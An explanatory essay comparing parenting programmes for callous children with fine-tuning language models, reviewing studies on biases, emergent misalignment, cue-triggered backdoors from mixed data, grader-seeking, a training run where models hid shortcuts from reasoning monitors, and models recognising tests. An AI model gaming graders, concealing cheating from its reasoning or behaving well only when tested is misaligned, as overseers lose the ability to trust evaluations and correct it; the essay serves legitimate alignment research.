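Adoption studies separate the effects of children's genes from the effects of the home they grow up in. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used a similar design on two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo is normally fine-tuned on a dataset called Tulu-2, and T5 on one called Flan. The researchers fine-tuned each model on both datasets. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which produced 12 models. The seeds change details such as the order of the examples.

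They measured 32 cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement known from research on people. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model what share of a budget it would allocate to a purpose. In a second version, they first asked whether it would allocate more than 74 per cent. The model's score is positive, up to 1, if its answer is higher in the second version, and negative if it is lower.

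The pattern is clearest in belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than by its logic. These average scores for logically valid arguments show the pattern.

| Base model | Fine-tuned on Tulu-2 | Fine-tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Both base models scored close to zero for the bias before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning brought the bias out, but its direction depended on the base model and hardly changed with different fine-tuning data.

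The pattern across all 32 biases is weaker. Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point in space and measured the distances between models. Models with the same base were about 11 per cent closer together than models with different bases, compared with 4 per cent for models that shared fine-tuning data. The researchers also used a standard measure of how well the points fall into groups, which runs from −1 to 1. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028, and random groupings scored 0.014.

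The base model therefore mattered more than the fine-tuning data, but neither accounted for much of the variation. Chance sometimes had a larger effect than either. With the same base model and data, OLMo's negativity bias score was −0.03, −0.68 or 0.10, depending on the random seed.

"Planted in pretraining" is also a slightly stronger claim than the study's design supports. OLMo and T5 differ in size and network structure as well as pretraining text, and any of these could have produced the difference. To save money, the researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones, and this could favour the base model. But they found the same pattern in six models that other groups had fully fine-tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral, which makes it less likely that LoRA explains the result.

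### Opinions that follow the fine-tuning data

Bhatia and colleagues also compared combinations of base models and fine-tuning data in their study of values, but they got the opposite result. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, or Alpaca, a collection of synthetic tasks. On immigration, WildChat made both kinds of model more neutral, while Alpaca made both more supportive. The small Llama model whose probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38 had trained on WildChat, and that probability came close to its peak within the first 9 per cent of the training steps. With Alpaca, it rose by only 0.01.

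This is likely because the chatbot in the WildChat conversations was GPT-3.5, which tends to give cautious, neutral answers to questions of opinion, and the new models learned to do the same.

Preference training then changed the model's values much less. The preferred and rejected answers in ordinary datasets usually express similar values, so comparing them teaches the model little about values. When Bhatia and colleagues made pairs that differed clearly in values, preference training could reshape the model's opinions. Even with ordinary pairs, the effect was not always small. Support for action on climate change rose by 0.01 with direct preference optimisation, 0.20 with reinforcement learning and 0.27 with SimPO. SimPO, the only one of the three that does nothing to keep the model close to its starting point, raised support the most on all three topics with reported figures.

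### Compassion for animals

A model can also acquire a value in midtraining and lose much of it soon afterwards. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) chose compassion for animals because developers rarely train for it, so other safety training was less likely to interfere. They started with a Llama model with 8 billion weights that its developer had already fine-tuned as an assistant. They trained one copy on about 2,500 documents, such as invented institutional reports in which concern for animal welfare leads to better results, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers.

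They tested the models with 26 questions about farming, wildlife, research and similar subjects. Another AI model judged whether each answer met standards such as considering the animals' interests and suggesting less harmful alternatives. The copy trained on documents scored 76.8 per cent, and the copy trained on questions and answers scored 40.4 per cent.

Both copies then went through ordinary fine-tuning unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples, the scores were 47.9 and 41.7 per cent. After 5,000, they were 52.2 and 51.7 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance.

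The documents used to train one copy contained 5.12 million tokens relevant to compassion, about 27 times the 0.19 million in the answers used to train the other. The first result therefore cannot show that documents teach a value better than questions and answers do, because the larger effect may be due only to the larger amount of text.

Both copies had trained on compassionate text, so they could have tied at the end because both kept some of the value, rather than because fine-tuning erased it. The copy trained on questions and answers improved from 40.4 to 51.7 per cent during training unrelated to animals. But Brazilek and Tidmarsh also found that ordinary fine-tuning improved the score of a base model that had no compassion training, so the test partly measures how well a model answers questions. The clearest loss was in the copy trained on documents, whose score fell by 29 points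 after the first 2,500 ordinary examples.

Some of the effect did last. In a separate comparison, models trained on documents about animals showed more compassion for humans than models trained on documents about urban density, although the animal documents never mentioned humans. The difference remained after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Size, trait or amount of fine-tuning

Brazilek and Tidmarsh recognise that their result conflicts with *Alignment Pretraining*, where the effect of documents survived far more fine-tuning. They suggest the order of training may explain the difference, because they trained on their documents after the model had become an assistant. But order is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because ordinary supervised fine-tuning also greatly reduced compassion in another of their experiments, which started from a base model.

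Model size doesn't explain the disagreement either. The model that lost most of its gain had 8 billion weights, and the models that kept theirs had 6.9 billion. Early text also had lasting effects on models with 1 to 2 billion weights. But the largest model in these experiments had 11 billion, and the leading commercial models are far more capable than any of those tested, so the results may not hold for them.

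The amount of fine-tuning matters, but not in simple proportion to the amount of earlier text. In the version of *Alignment Pretraining* with an extra stage at the end, the models received 0.5 billion tokens of good examples and then about 4 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning, and they kept most of the benefit. A further 728 million tokens of training on programming and multiple-choice questions did not return the models to where pretraining had left them. In the animal study, fine-tuning on 5,000 short examples removed the advantage, even though they contained far fewer tokens than the earlier documents. The absolute quantity of early text may be what matters, since even the smallest version by Tice and colleagues used about a hundred times as much as the animal study. The swap experiment also suggests that more fine-tuning can strengthen a tendency. T5's belief bias was 0.10 after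 a reduced version of its usual fine-tuning and 0.50 in the published model, which had the full version.

The trait that researchers measure probably explains more. Fine-tuning data that contains opinions on immigration can quickly change a model's own opinions on the subject. Few fine-tuning examples deal with anchoring or with an AI's choice of successor, so what the model learned earlier may still determine its behavior there. This would explain why the two experiments that crossed base models with fine-tuning data had opposite results. It would also explain why post-training evened out the psychopathy scores but not the misaligned choices, if the polite and considerate answers used in post-training bear more directly on revenge than on power.

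Whether it helps to remove bad text from pretraining may also depend on the trait. Tice and colleagues reduced misaligned choices by removing text about AI, and a small benefit remained after post-training. Maini and colleagues found that a model trained only on safe pages complied with more harmful requests. A model has to learn something about harm before it can recognise and refuse a harmful request, but it can choose the honest one of two options without being trained on stories about murderous robots.

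These explanations come from comparing studies that differ in many ways at once. A better test, which none of these studies ran, would be to fine-tune the unfiltered model from *Alignment Pretraining* on increasing amounts of examples about deception, shutdown and power, and see whether it ever caught up with the model trained on good examples from the start.

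## Whether retraining a model lasts and generalises

Some children slipped back in the months after a parenting programme, but a model cannot slip back with time alone, because its weights stay the same until somebody trains it again. However, developers retrain their models often, and other companies fine-tune published models for their own purposes. A repair therefore has to survive later training. It also has to hold for requests that the corrective examples didn't cover.

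### Drift back towards pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they had after pretraining. They call this tendency elasticity and argue for it by treating a language model as a program for compressing text.

A good compression program gives short codes to likely words and long codes to unlikely ones. The ideal code length in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of the word's probability, so a word with probability 1/2 needs one bit and a word with probability 1/1,024 needs ten. A model that predicts a text well can therefore compress it well.

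A model of limited size cannot compress all its training data perfectly. Ji and colleagues compare the data to a region with one large city, which is the pretraining text, and some villages, one of which is the fine-tuning data. Money goes to the city first because spending it there adds more to the region's total output. Similarly, when training on a small amount of new text makes the model compress its earlier data less well, the fine-tuning data is affected most.

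Their main theorem says how much more. Up to a constant factor,

loss of fit to fine-tuning data ÷ loss of fit to pretraining data = amount of pretraining data ÷ amount of fine-tuning data

If a model's pretraining used 1,000 times as much text as its fine-tuning, further training on new text does roughly 1,000 times as much damage to what the model learned in fine-tuning as to what it learned in pretraining. Similarly, when someone pulls on two springs joined end to end, the weaker one stretches further.

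The theorem is less relevant to real fine-tuning than it looks, because it describes a model that trains on all the text together. Developers train in stages, and the latest examples can have an influence far out of proportion to their share of the total. For instance, Tice and colleagues found that text added at the very end had the strongest effect on their base models.

The experiments therefore matter more than the theorem. In the first, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights and saved a copy after each third of the examples. They then trained earlier copies on answers written by later ones, and vice versa. In all 27 comparisons, prediction error on the new training answers was lower when a later copy was trained on an earlier copy's answers. For the smallest model on one set of general instructions, the error was 0.167 going from the third copy back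 to the first, and 0.235 going from the first to the third. In some other comparisons the difference was tiny.

Going back may be easier simply because the third copy had already trained on everything the first copy had seen, while the first copy had never seen the later examples. All the copies had also had some fine-tuning, so none returned to the state the model was in after pretraining.

The second experiment tested how well good behaviour survives bad training. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples and then on 100 to 2,000 bad ones. The examples were positive and negative film reviews in one version, and safe and unsafe answers in another. Models with more good training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The scores fell steeply and then levelled off, which Ji and colleagues interpret as a quick return to pretraining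 behaviour followed by resistance to further change.

A model's higher starting point would explain why it fell more steeply, but not why it ended lower. Still, the bad examples taught the opposite behaviour directly, and a model trained on negative reviews will write negative reviews whether or not it is returning to an earlier disposition. Further training on something unrelated is a better test. *Safety Pretraining* reports such a case, in which training on mathematics problems undid one model's refusals.

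The initial fall was faster in larger models (from 0.5 to 7 billion weights) and in models with more pretraining (from 2 to 3 trillion tokens). If both trends continue, the leading models would be especially hard to repair permanently. Ji and colleagues lacked the resources to follow a model through all of its training, and the models they tested were far smaller than the leading ones.

### Clean examples that strengthen bad ones

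In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave in response to a cue and found that later safety training could leave this behaviour intact. More recent work shows that good examples can even help create such behaviour.

A developer who suspects that a training set contains bad examples might dilute them with many good ones. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that this can make a model pick up a behaviour that it would not have learned from the bad examples alone. They told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction about German. A copy trained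 on the mixture answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

They found the same pattern in very different experiments. The table shows how often the unwanted behaviour occurred when the cue was present.

| Behaviour | Cue | Bad examples only | Mixed with clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | The name Michael | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century | The name Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% |
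| Misreading a handwritten digit as 7 | A white patch | 9.8% | 60.5% |
| Giving misaligned answers | An instruction to care only about passing the grading script | 6.7% | 15.7% |

In the last experiment, the bad examples showed a model gaming the criteria for minor tasks, and the cue was an explicit instruction to do so. Developers use such instructions in training so that the model behaves badly only when told to. Under an ordinary instruction, the model was no worse than before training.

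Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. Suppose the task (continuing a list) contributes an amount *a* to the trait and the cue (the name Michael) contributes *b*. Every bad example contains both, so training on bad examples alone shows only that

a + b = 1

Many pairs of values fit, and the usual preference for small weights gives most of the credit to the task. The trait then stays hidden when somebody mentions Michael and asks for a short story, because a story is a different task. Clean examples contain the task without the cue or the trait, so they add

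a = 0

which leaves *b* = 1. The model now associates the trait with the name, whatever the task.

This does not make clean data dangerous in general. When the researchers removed the cue from the bad German examples, the effect disappeared, and adding unrelated instructions to the mixture weakened it. They mixed the clean examples in from the start, so the experiments do not show what would happen if a developer added them later as a correction. In practice, someone who tests a dataset's bad part on its own, or tests the finished model without the cue, could find nothing wrong.

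### How narrow training changes a model's whole character

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. This spread from a narrow fault to general bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), found that training on insecure code was only one of many causes of broad misalignment. The researchers wrote questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and paired them with either correct or incorrect answers. Training GPT-4o on incorrect answers in any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ten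 quick ways to make money, its first suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money. Training on subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than training on absurd ones.

An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. A wish for more power was not enough. By this standard, a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so earlier safety training gave little protection.

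Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. The researchers scored a reasoning model's own answers higher when they were wrong, without giving it any bad answers to copy. A score carries far less information than a written answer, but the model still became misaligned in several fields. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already had a malicious character available that was easy to bring out. One model referred to a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning.

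To look for this character, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text. They searched 2.1 million features for those that became more active after the bad training. The one that affected misalignment most responded mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters, and they named it the toxic persona. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made such answers rarer.

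Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four open models. They searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the relevant pattern of activity can be found in a model before any harmful fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning cannot have created it.

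It is less clear how often this happens by accident. Researchers at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning also became misaligned outside those tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce this outside Anthropic's training system in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their title indicates that they succeeded only in part.

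### How quickly good behaviour returned

Wang and colleagues tried to repair the model they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code. After retraining on about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned, all from a single ambiguous case. A similar amount of correct health advice, though unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent.

This is the fastest repair in any of the experiments described here, but it corrected something the model had only just learned. GPT-4o had been trained extensively as an assistant before its brief fine-tuning on insecure code. The correction had to undo only that fine-tuning, and everything the model had learned earlier helped. Elasticity would predict that a fault like this is easy to correct and that one from pretraining is hard to correct. Wang and colleagues say that light fine-tuning may not correct other kinds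 of misalignment.

Good examples also helped when the OpenAI researchers mixed them in from the start. Misalignment appeared when the share of bad examples reached a quarter for subtly wrong health advice and three quarters for insecure code. Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples could do harm, but in their experiments a cue separated the bad examples from the good. The OpenAI mixtures had no such deliberate cue.

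### Antisocial characters from questionnaires

An even smaller dataset can change how a model describes its own character. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on questionnaires that psychologists use to measure three antisocial traits in adults: psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people for one's own ends). Each training example paired one questionnaire statement with strong agreement or strong disagreement, whichever gave the higher score for the trait. The Machiavellian set had only 36 statements.

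The researchers trained seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in this way, then tested them on other questionnaires, moral dilemmas and a task in which lying would earn money at someone else's expense. The table gives average results.

| Measure | Before training | After Machiavellian training | After psychopathic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism (1 to 5) | 2.73 | 4.22 | 3.96 |
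| Psychopathy (1 to 5) | 2.16 | 3.86 | 3.58 |
| Not enjoying others' pain (1 to 5) | 4.64 | 2.39 | 2.89 |
| Understanding others' feelings (1 to 5) | 3.62 | 3.63 | 3.84 |
| Approving of clearly unjustified harm | 22.3% | 54.0% | 50.2% |
| Selfish lies (out of 3) | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.53 |

The models still reported understanding other people's feelings, but became far less likely to report caring about them. Lulla and colleagues had also tested 318 people, and enjoying other people's pain was the best predictor of a high psychopathy score in that group. The researchers conclude that the changes in the models closely resemble human antisocial profiles.

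The resemblance is looser than that suggests. Models trained on the psychopathy or narcissism questionnaires still scored highest on Machiavellianism, so the training seems to have produced something closer to one generally unpleasant character than to three distinct ones. The models also varied a great deal, with a standard deviation of 26.5 percentage points in approval of unjustified harm after Machiavellian training.

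The result is also less surprising than emergent misalignment from insecure code, because the training statements described attitudes to other people and most of the tests covered the same attitudes in different words. Even the dilemmas and lies were hypothetical choices. A model that chooses to deceive somebody for money in a hypothetical case might not do so while carrying out a real task for a user.

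Lulla and colleagues also trained models on the opposite answers, and the models' combined score for the three traits fell from 2.73 to 1.89. A few dozen statements can push a model in either direction. But these models all started from the ordinary versions, so the study did not directly test repair, which would have meant retraining an antisocial model on the kinder answers.

### Models that follow the grader

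Retraining can also improve a model's answers for the wrong reason. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin in a video game. The program learned to run to the right, where the coin had always been, and kept doing so after they moved the coin. Nobody could have seen the mistake before then.

A language model can make a similar mistake about its grader, the program that scores its answers during reinforcement learning. For example, developers who want the model to be honest may reward honesty. A model that has learned to be honest will then give the same answers as one that has learned to produce whatever the grader rewards.

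Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training, and fine-tuned each copy on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. They then gave the models coding work in which finishing the task conflicted with keeping a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often the models broke the promise.

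| Copy of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late copy usually did what the documents said the grader wanted, even though the documents also said that OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite.

The researchers saw the same trend with trivial preferences, such as which kind of quotation mark to use in code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's supposed preference affected the models' choices more as training went on. When the documents gave users and developers opposing preferences and left the grader out, the models' choices changed comparatively little. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on its tasks also raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86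 points.

The o3 run had no safety training, so these figures do not describe the product OpenAI released, but they do show that a model can become more sensitive to its grader without anyone intending it. More training of the same kind may not help. The usual remedy for a mistake like the one in the video game is to add examples in which the coin is somewhere else. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will pass those examples too, leaving no errors for the training to correct.

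### A penalty that changed the written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out how a model reached its result. This works only if the reasoning stays informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for earning a high score without properly doing the task accidentally covered the model's written reasoning as well.

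The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions increased by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end.

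If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled. Anyone who judged the training by the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement while its conduct was getting worse. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed about the same, so the penalty is the likely cause. The penalised run was small and did not contribute to any released model, and at the end the reasoning still revealed almost two thirds of the shortcuts. Dragan and Popa give it as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

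### When a model recognises a test

Developers normally check a repair by giving the model situations in which it used to misbehave. This check is reliable only if the model treats the tests like real requests, and Højmark and colleagues found that some models did not. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Developers would want this answer, but the reasoning suggests that the model might choose differently if it expected no grader.

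A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *m* of ordinary situations, recognises a share *r* of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. The tests will then show

measured misconduct = (1 − r) × m

With *m* at 20 per cent and *r* at 50 per cent, the model misbehaves in 10 per cent of tests. If that figure falls to 2 per cent after retraining, real misconduct may have fallen to 4 per cent, with *r* unchanged. Or real misconduct may still be 20 per cent, and the model may now recognise 90 per cent of the tests. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would measure the 2 per cent more precisely, but it would not show which explanation is correct.

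Retraining may make a model behave well in general or only when it seems to be tested, since examples of good behaviour in test-like situations may also teach the model to recognise those situations. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which alignment training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

Their own method partly avoids the problem. A statement about the grader might look like a test if it appeared in the prompt, so they put it in the training documents and compared two copies of the model that had learned opposite things about the grader. If the model cared only about honesty, both copies should behave the same. Examining the model's internal features is another option, since it does not rely entirely on the model's answers. Neither method measures how the model behaves in ordinary use.

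### The five tests of repair applied to models

Retraining clearly improves a model's conduct, often with very few examples, but it is harder to tell whether it changes the disposition. Wang and colleagues compared two repaired models, one retrained on secure code and the other on health advice. Both had almost stopped giving malicious answers, but the model retrained on health advice was still more likely than the other to write insecure code. The health advice had stopped the fault from spreading to other subjects but had done less to correct the insecure coding itself.

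They also examined a model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks. It gave no malicious answers in their main test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than before. In other tests, it showed more deception and sabotage of oversight. Good behaviour on one test is therefore poor evidence that a disposition has changed.

When a fault came from fine-tuning, the normal range is easy to define because researchers can compare the repaired model with the version they started from. Wang and colleagues did this with a broader set of bad behaviours. All became less common during retraining, but after 180 steps some were still more common than in the original GPT-4o. A fault from pretraining leaves no earlier fault-free version, so researchers have to compare the repaired model with a second model pretrained without the suspect text.

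Whether a repair lasts depends on what training comes next, as *Safety Pretraining* showed with mathematics problems. Adding more corrective examples may not prevent a relapse. In Ji and colleagues' second experiment, the models with the most good training ended up worst. But that experiment used deliberately bad examples, and training on ordinary tasks may do less damage.

A repair is most likely to fail unnoticed in new settings. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment with the grading script, an instruction that resembled the cue but had not appeared in training also brought out part of the misbehaviour. A developer who has the training data can look for such cues and test them, but a developer working with a model that somebody else trained may not know which cues to try.

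## Where the comparison between children and models holds and fails

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed building a program like a child's mind and educating it, instead of trying to write an adult mind. Writers on AI have compared training with child-rearing ever since. Using the treatment of callous children as a guide to fine-tuning, however, requires three premises.

1. Pretraining is to a model what genes, or early childhood, are to a child.
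2. Fine-tuning is to a model what treatment is to a child.
3. A model that needs correcting starts out much like a child with CU traits.

People who accept all three might expect fine-tuning to improve a model's conduct more than its disposition, since treatment seems to do the same for children with callous-unemotional traits.

### Premise 1: Pretraining as genes or early childhood

This premise contains two different comparisons. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) makes a genetic comparison, likening a newborn's inborn structure to the leanings a model gets from its architecture (the design of the network) and its pretraining. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) compares pretraining to a child's upbringing. It proposes training a model on text that is arranged in a chosen order, presented as first-person experience,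 and designed to teach values from the start.

Comparing pretraining to genes leads to different advice than comparing it to early childhood. A therapist can't change a child's genes, so they have to work on the child's surroundings. If pretraining were like genes, developers would have to look for something like the diet for phenylketonuria, which prevents the harm but leaves the cause in place. Adults can improve a child's early experiences, and the effect of those experiences may depend on the child's age. If pretraining is like early childhood, developers should improve the pretraining text and find out whether its timing matters.

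The genetic comparison is the weaker one, because a model learns from its pretraining text. Tice and colleagues cut their base model's misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent by adding about 1 per cent of new text to that pretraining. All their models had the same architecture, so architecture could not explain any of the differences between them. The text could not have explained any differences if they had instead trained several architectures on the same text. Heritability in children likewise depends on what varies within the group studied.

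According to *Formal Raising* (2026), Turing traced an adult mind to its initial state, its education and its other experience. A model's initial state is its architecture, its learning algorithm and its random initial weights. Ordinary pretraining is then mostly "other experience", and fine-tuning is education.

Even so, pretraining works differently from childhood. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of possible future AI that learns as brains do, explains that in pretraining, whatever the model observes becomes something it does. If the next letter in the text is "a", the algorithm makes the model more likely to write "a" in that position. A girl who sees a classmate trip somebody learns what tripping looks like and what follows, but she will do it herself only if she wants to. She may copy a friend and deliberately avoid copying someone she dislikes.

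Children also learn by dealing with other people, while a model in pretraining learns from a fixed collection of text. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) warns that even if a model's abilities developed along the same curve as a child's, this would not show that the same process produced them.

Some writers argue that nurture matters more than nature for AI, and that a system with a sufficiently human childhood would end up with human values. They point out that capable networks tend to learn similar concepts from similar data. Critics reply that an upbringing affects only a learner equipped to respond to it. A program built to learn chess would learn only chess, even if it lived with a loving family. The adoption research supports the critics' general point. Praise from adoptive mothers seemed to matter most for fearless toddlers, which suggests that the same home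 can affect two children differently, and learning algorithms differ from one another far more than children do.

### Premise 2: Fine-tuning as treatment

A parenting programme reaches the child indirectly. The therapist coaches a parent, who then has to behave differently at home, and the child has to notice and respond. That response makes it easier or harder for the parent to continue. *Out of Sync* studies this exchange in families who receive PCIT. It measures synchrony, or how well a parent and child coordinate their behaviour and mood, because conscience and empathy develop partly through it. Earlier studies found more synchrony after similar treatment, but they did not look separately at children with CU traits and mostly left out fathers.

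Fine-tuning has no such chain, because the algorithm changes the model's weights directly. A model cannot skip a session or sulk through one.

Modest results in children are therefore a poor reason to expect equally modest results from fine-tuning. If a child is still callous after a programme, the parents may hardly have used what they learned. On Merseyside, for instance, parents attended only about half the sessions. When a model keeps a fault after fine-tuning, the examples may have been the wrong ones or too few, but the model certainly received them.

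Treatment also has an advantage over fine-tuning, because parents who have learned to praise their child can keep doing so for years after the last session, whereas a model gets no more training once the developer stops.

The comparison holds in one important respect, which is that therapists and ordinary fine-tuning both work from behaviour. Brazilek and Tidmarsh describe how this could leave a fault in place. A base model has read many examples of helpful AI assistants and much expert discussion of how they might go wrong. When fine-tuning starts, it might play a sincerely helpful assistant or one that only pretends to be. If both would give the same answers during training, the algorithm has no error to correct, and the model will keep whichever character it started with.

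This thought experiment assumes that no training example separates the two characters. Developers can search for situations in which a sincere assistant and a pretender would act differently. They can also examine and alter the model's internal activity in far more detail than is possible with a child's brain. But if they rely on good answers alone, they may not be able to tell which character they have trained, just as a therapist may not be able to tell whether a patient has changed or has only learned what to say.

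### How large is the dose?

Treatment takes up very little of a child's life, and fine-tuning is a small part of a model's training. The children who received PCIT-CU were 4.84 years old on average, and Fleming and colleagues offered each family 21 one-hour sessions. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day will by that age have been awake for

4.84 × 365 × 12 ≈ 21,200 hours

The sessions add up to about 0.1 per cent of the child's waking life so far. Three were for the parent alone, so the child attended at most 18.

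Parents also practise at home, which adds much more to the total. Families who finished took about 36 weeks. If parents used the techniques for an hour a day over that time, they would add about 250 hours, or 1.2 per cent of the child's waking life, rising to about 3,000 hours, or 14 per cent, if they responded differently all day.

For a model, the simplest measure is the number of tokens. The table uses the amounts of text from the experiment by Tice and colleagues, and figures for two openly published models from *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026).

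| Model | Pretraining tokens | Fine-tuning tokens | Fine-tuning share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models by Tice and colleagues | 550 billion | About 4 billion | 0.7% |
| Olmo 3 | 5.93 trillion | 45 billion | 0.8% |
| SmolLM3 | 11.2 trillion | 37.5 billion | 0.3% |

Most fine-tuning examples teach skills and have little to do with good conduct. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, about 150,000 of the 2.15 million example conversations concerned safety. If the safety conversations were of average length, they made up about 0.05 per cent of all the text the model trained on.

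Later training can make up a larger share of the total when measured by computing time. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports how long graphics processors (GPUs) worked on each stage of Olmo 3. The larger reasoning model, with 32 billion weights, used 1.12 million GPU hours for its base and 96,561 for its own later training, or 7.9 per cent of the total. The share was 0.6 per cent for the version that answers without long reasoning. Both percentages leave out an early round of fine-tuning that the two versions shared.

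The 7.9 per cent overstates how much correction the reasoning model received, because it includes energy used in a step that does not itself change the weights. Morrison and colleagues found that 87 per cent of the energy in the model's separate training went into this step, writing trial answers for reinforcement learning.

Depending on what one counts, the dose ranges from 0.1 to 14 per cent for the child and from 0.05 to 8 per cent for the model. The overlap means very little, because an hour of childhood and a token of text are different units and neither share measures how much the learner changed, since one frightening afternoon can affect a child more than a year of routine meals.

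Vergara-Browne and colleagues offer a better way to think about why a small amount of later training can do so much. They examine the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a language model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mainly brings them out. To make this precise, they consider the shortest computer program that reaches a given score on a task, such as solving 90 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. The information a model contains about the task is then

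length of shortest program without the model − length of shortest program that can use the model

The program might need only a prompt or a few training examples if it can use a model, but otherwise it would have to contain everything needed to understand English and do arithmetic. Nobody can calculate the length of the shortest possible program, so the researchers searched for short programs that worked. Some programs of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, were enough for strong performance.

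Fine-tuning still contributed a lot. The researchers typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to get the best performance from a base model, but far shorter ones after post-training. They tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, so their results do not directly concern character. But if a model can already produce the wanted behaviour, a little fine-tuning may be enough to bring it out, and a little of the wrong fine-tuning may be enough to bring out something worse.

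### Premise 3: Similar starting points

A minority of children have callous-unemotional (CU) traits. They tend to show these traits at home, at school and with friends, and playing a kind character in a school play does not change that.

A base model has no single character of this sort. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) summarises a theory called the persona selection model, which holds that a model learns many personas (characters it can play) during pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them as the assistant. If so, fine-tuning is more like selecting a character than changing a child's disposition. The pretraining text contains both gentle and cruel people, and developers have to get the model to play the right one reliably.

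Researchers can easily make a model callous, which supports this theory. Lulla and colleagues did so by training on as few as 36 questionnaire statements, and nobody would expect a questionnaire to make a kind child callous. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) used no training. They strengthened internal features linked to psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism in a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The model became far more exploitative, aggressive and callous in new situations, but performed as well as before at understanding other people's feelings.

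Berg and Lulla report an effect size of 10.62, many times larger than any in the child trials. The figures are not comparable, because repeated answers from one model may vary much less than the scores of different people. A four-point difference gives an effect size of 0.5 when the standard deviation is 8, but 10 when it is 0.4.

Some models change easily, but this does not prove that every disposition in every model is shallow. After long post-training, a model may play the assistant character by default in nearly all situations, which is much closer to a disposition in a child. A callous child is therefore better compared to an assistant whose default character is bad.

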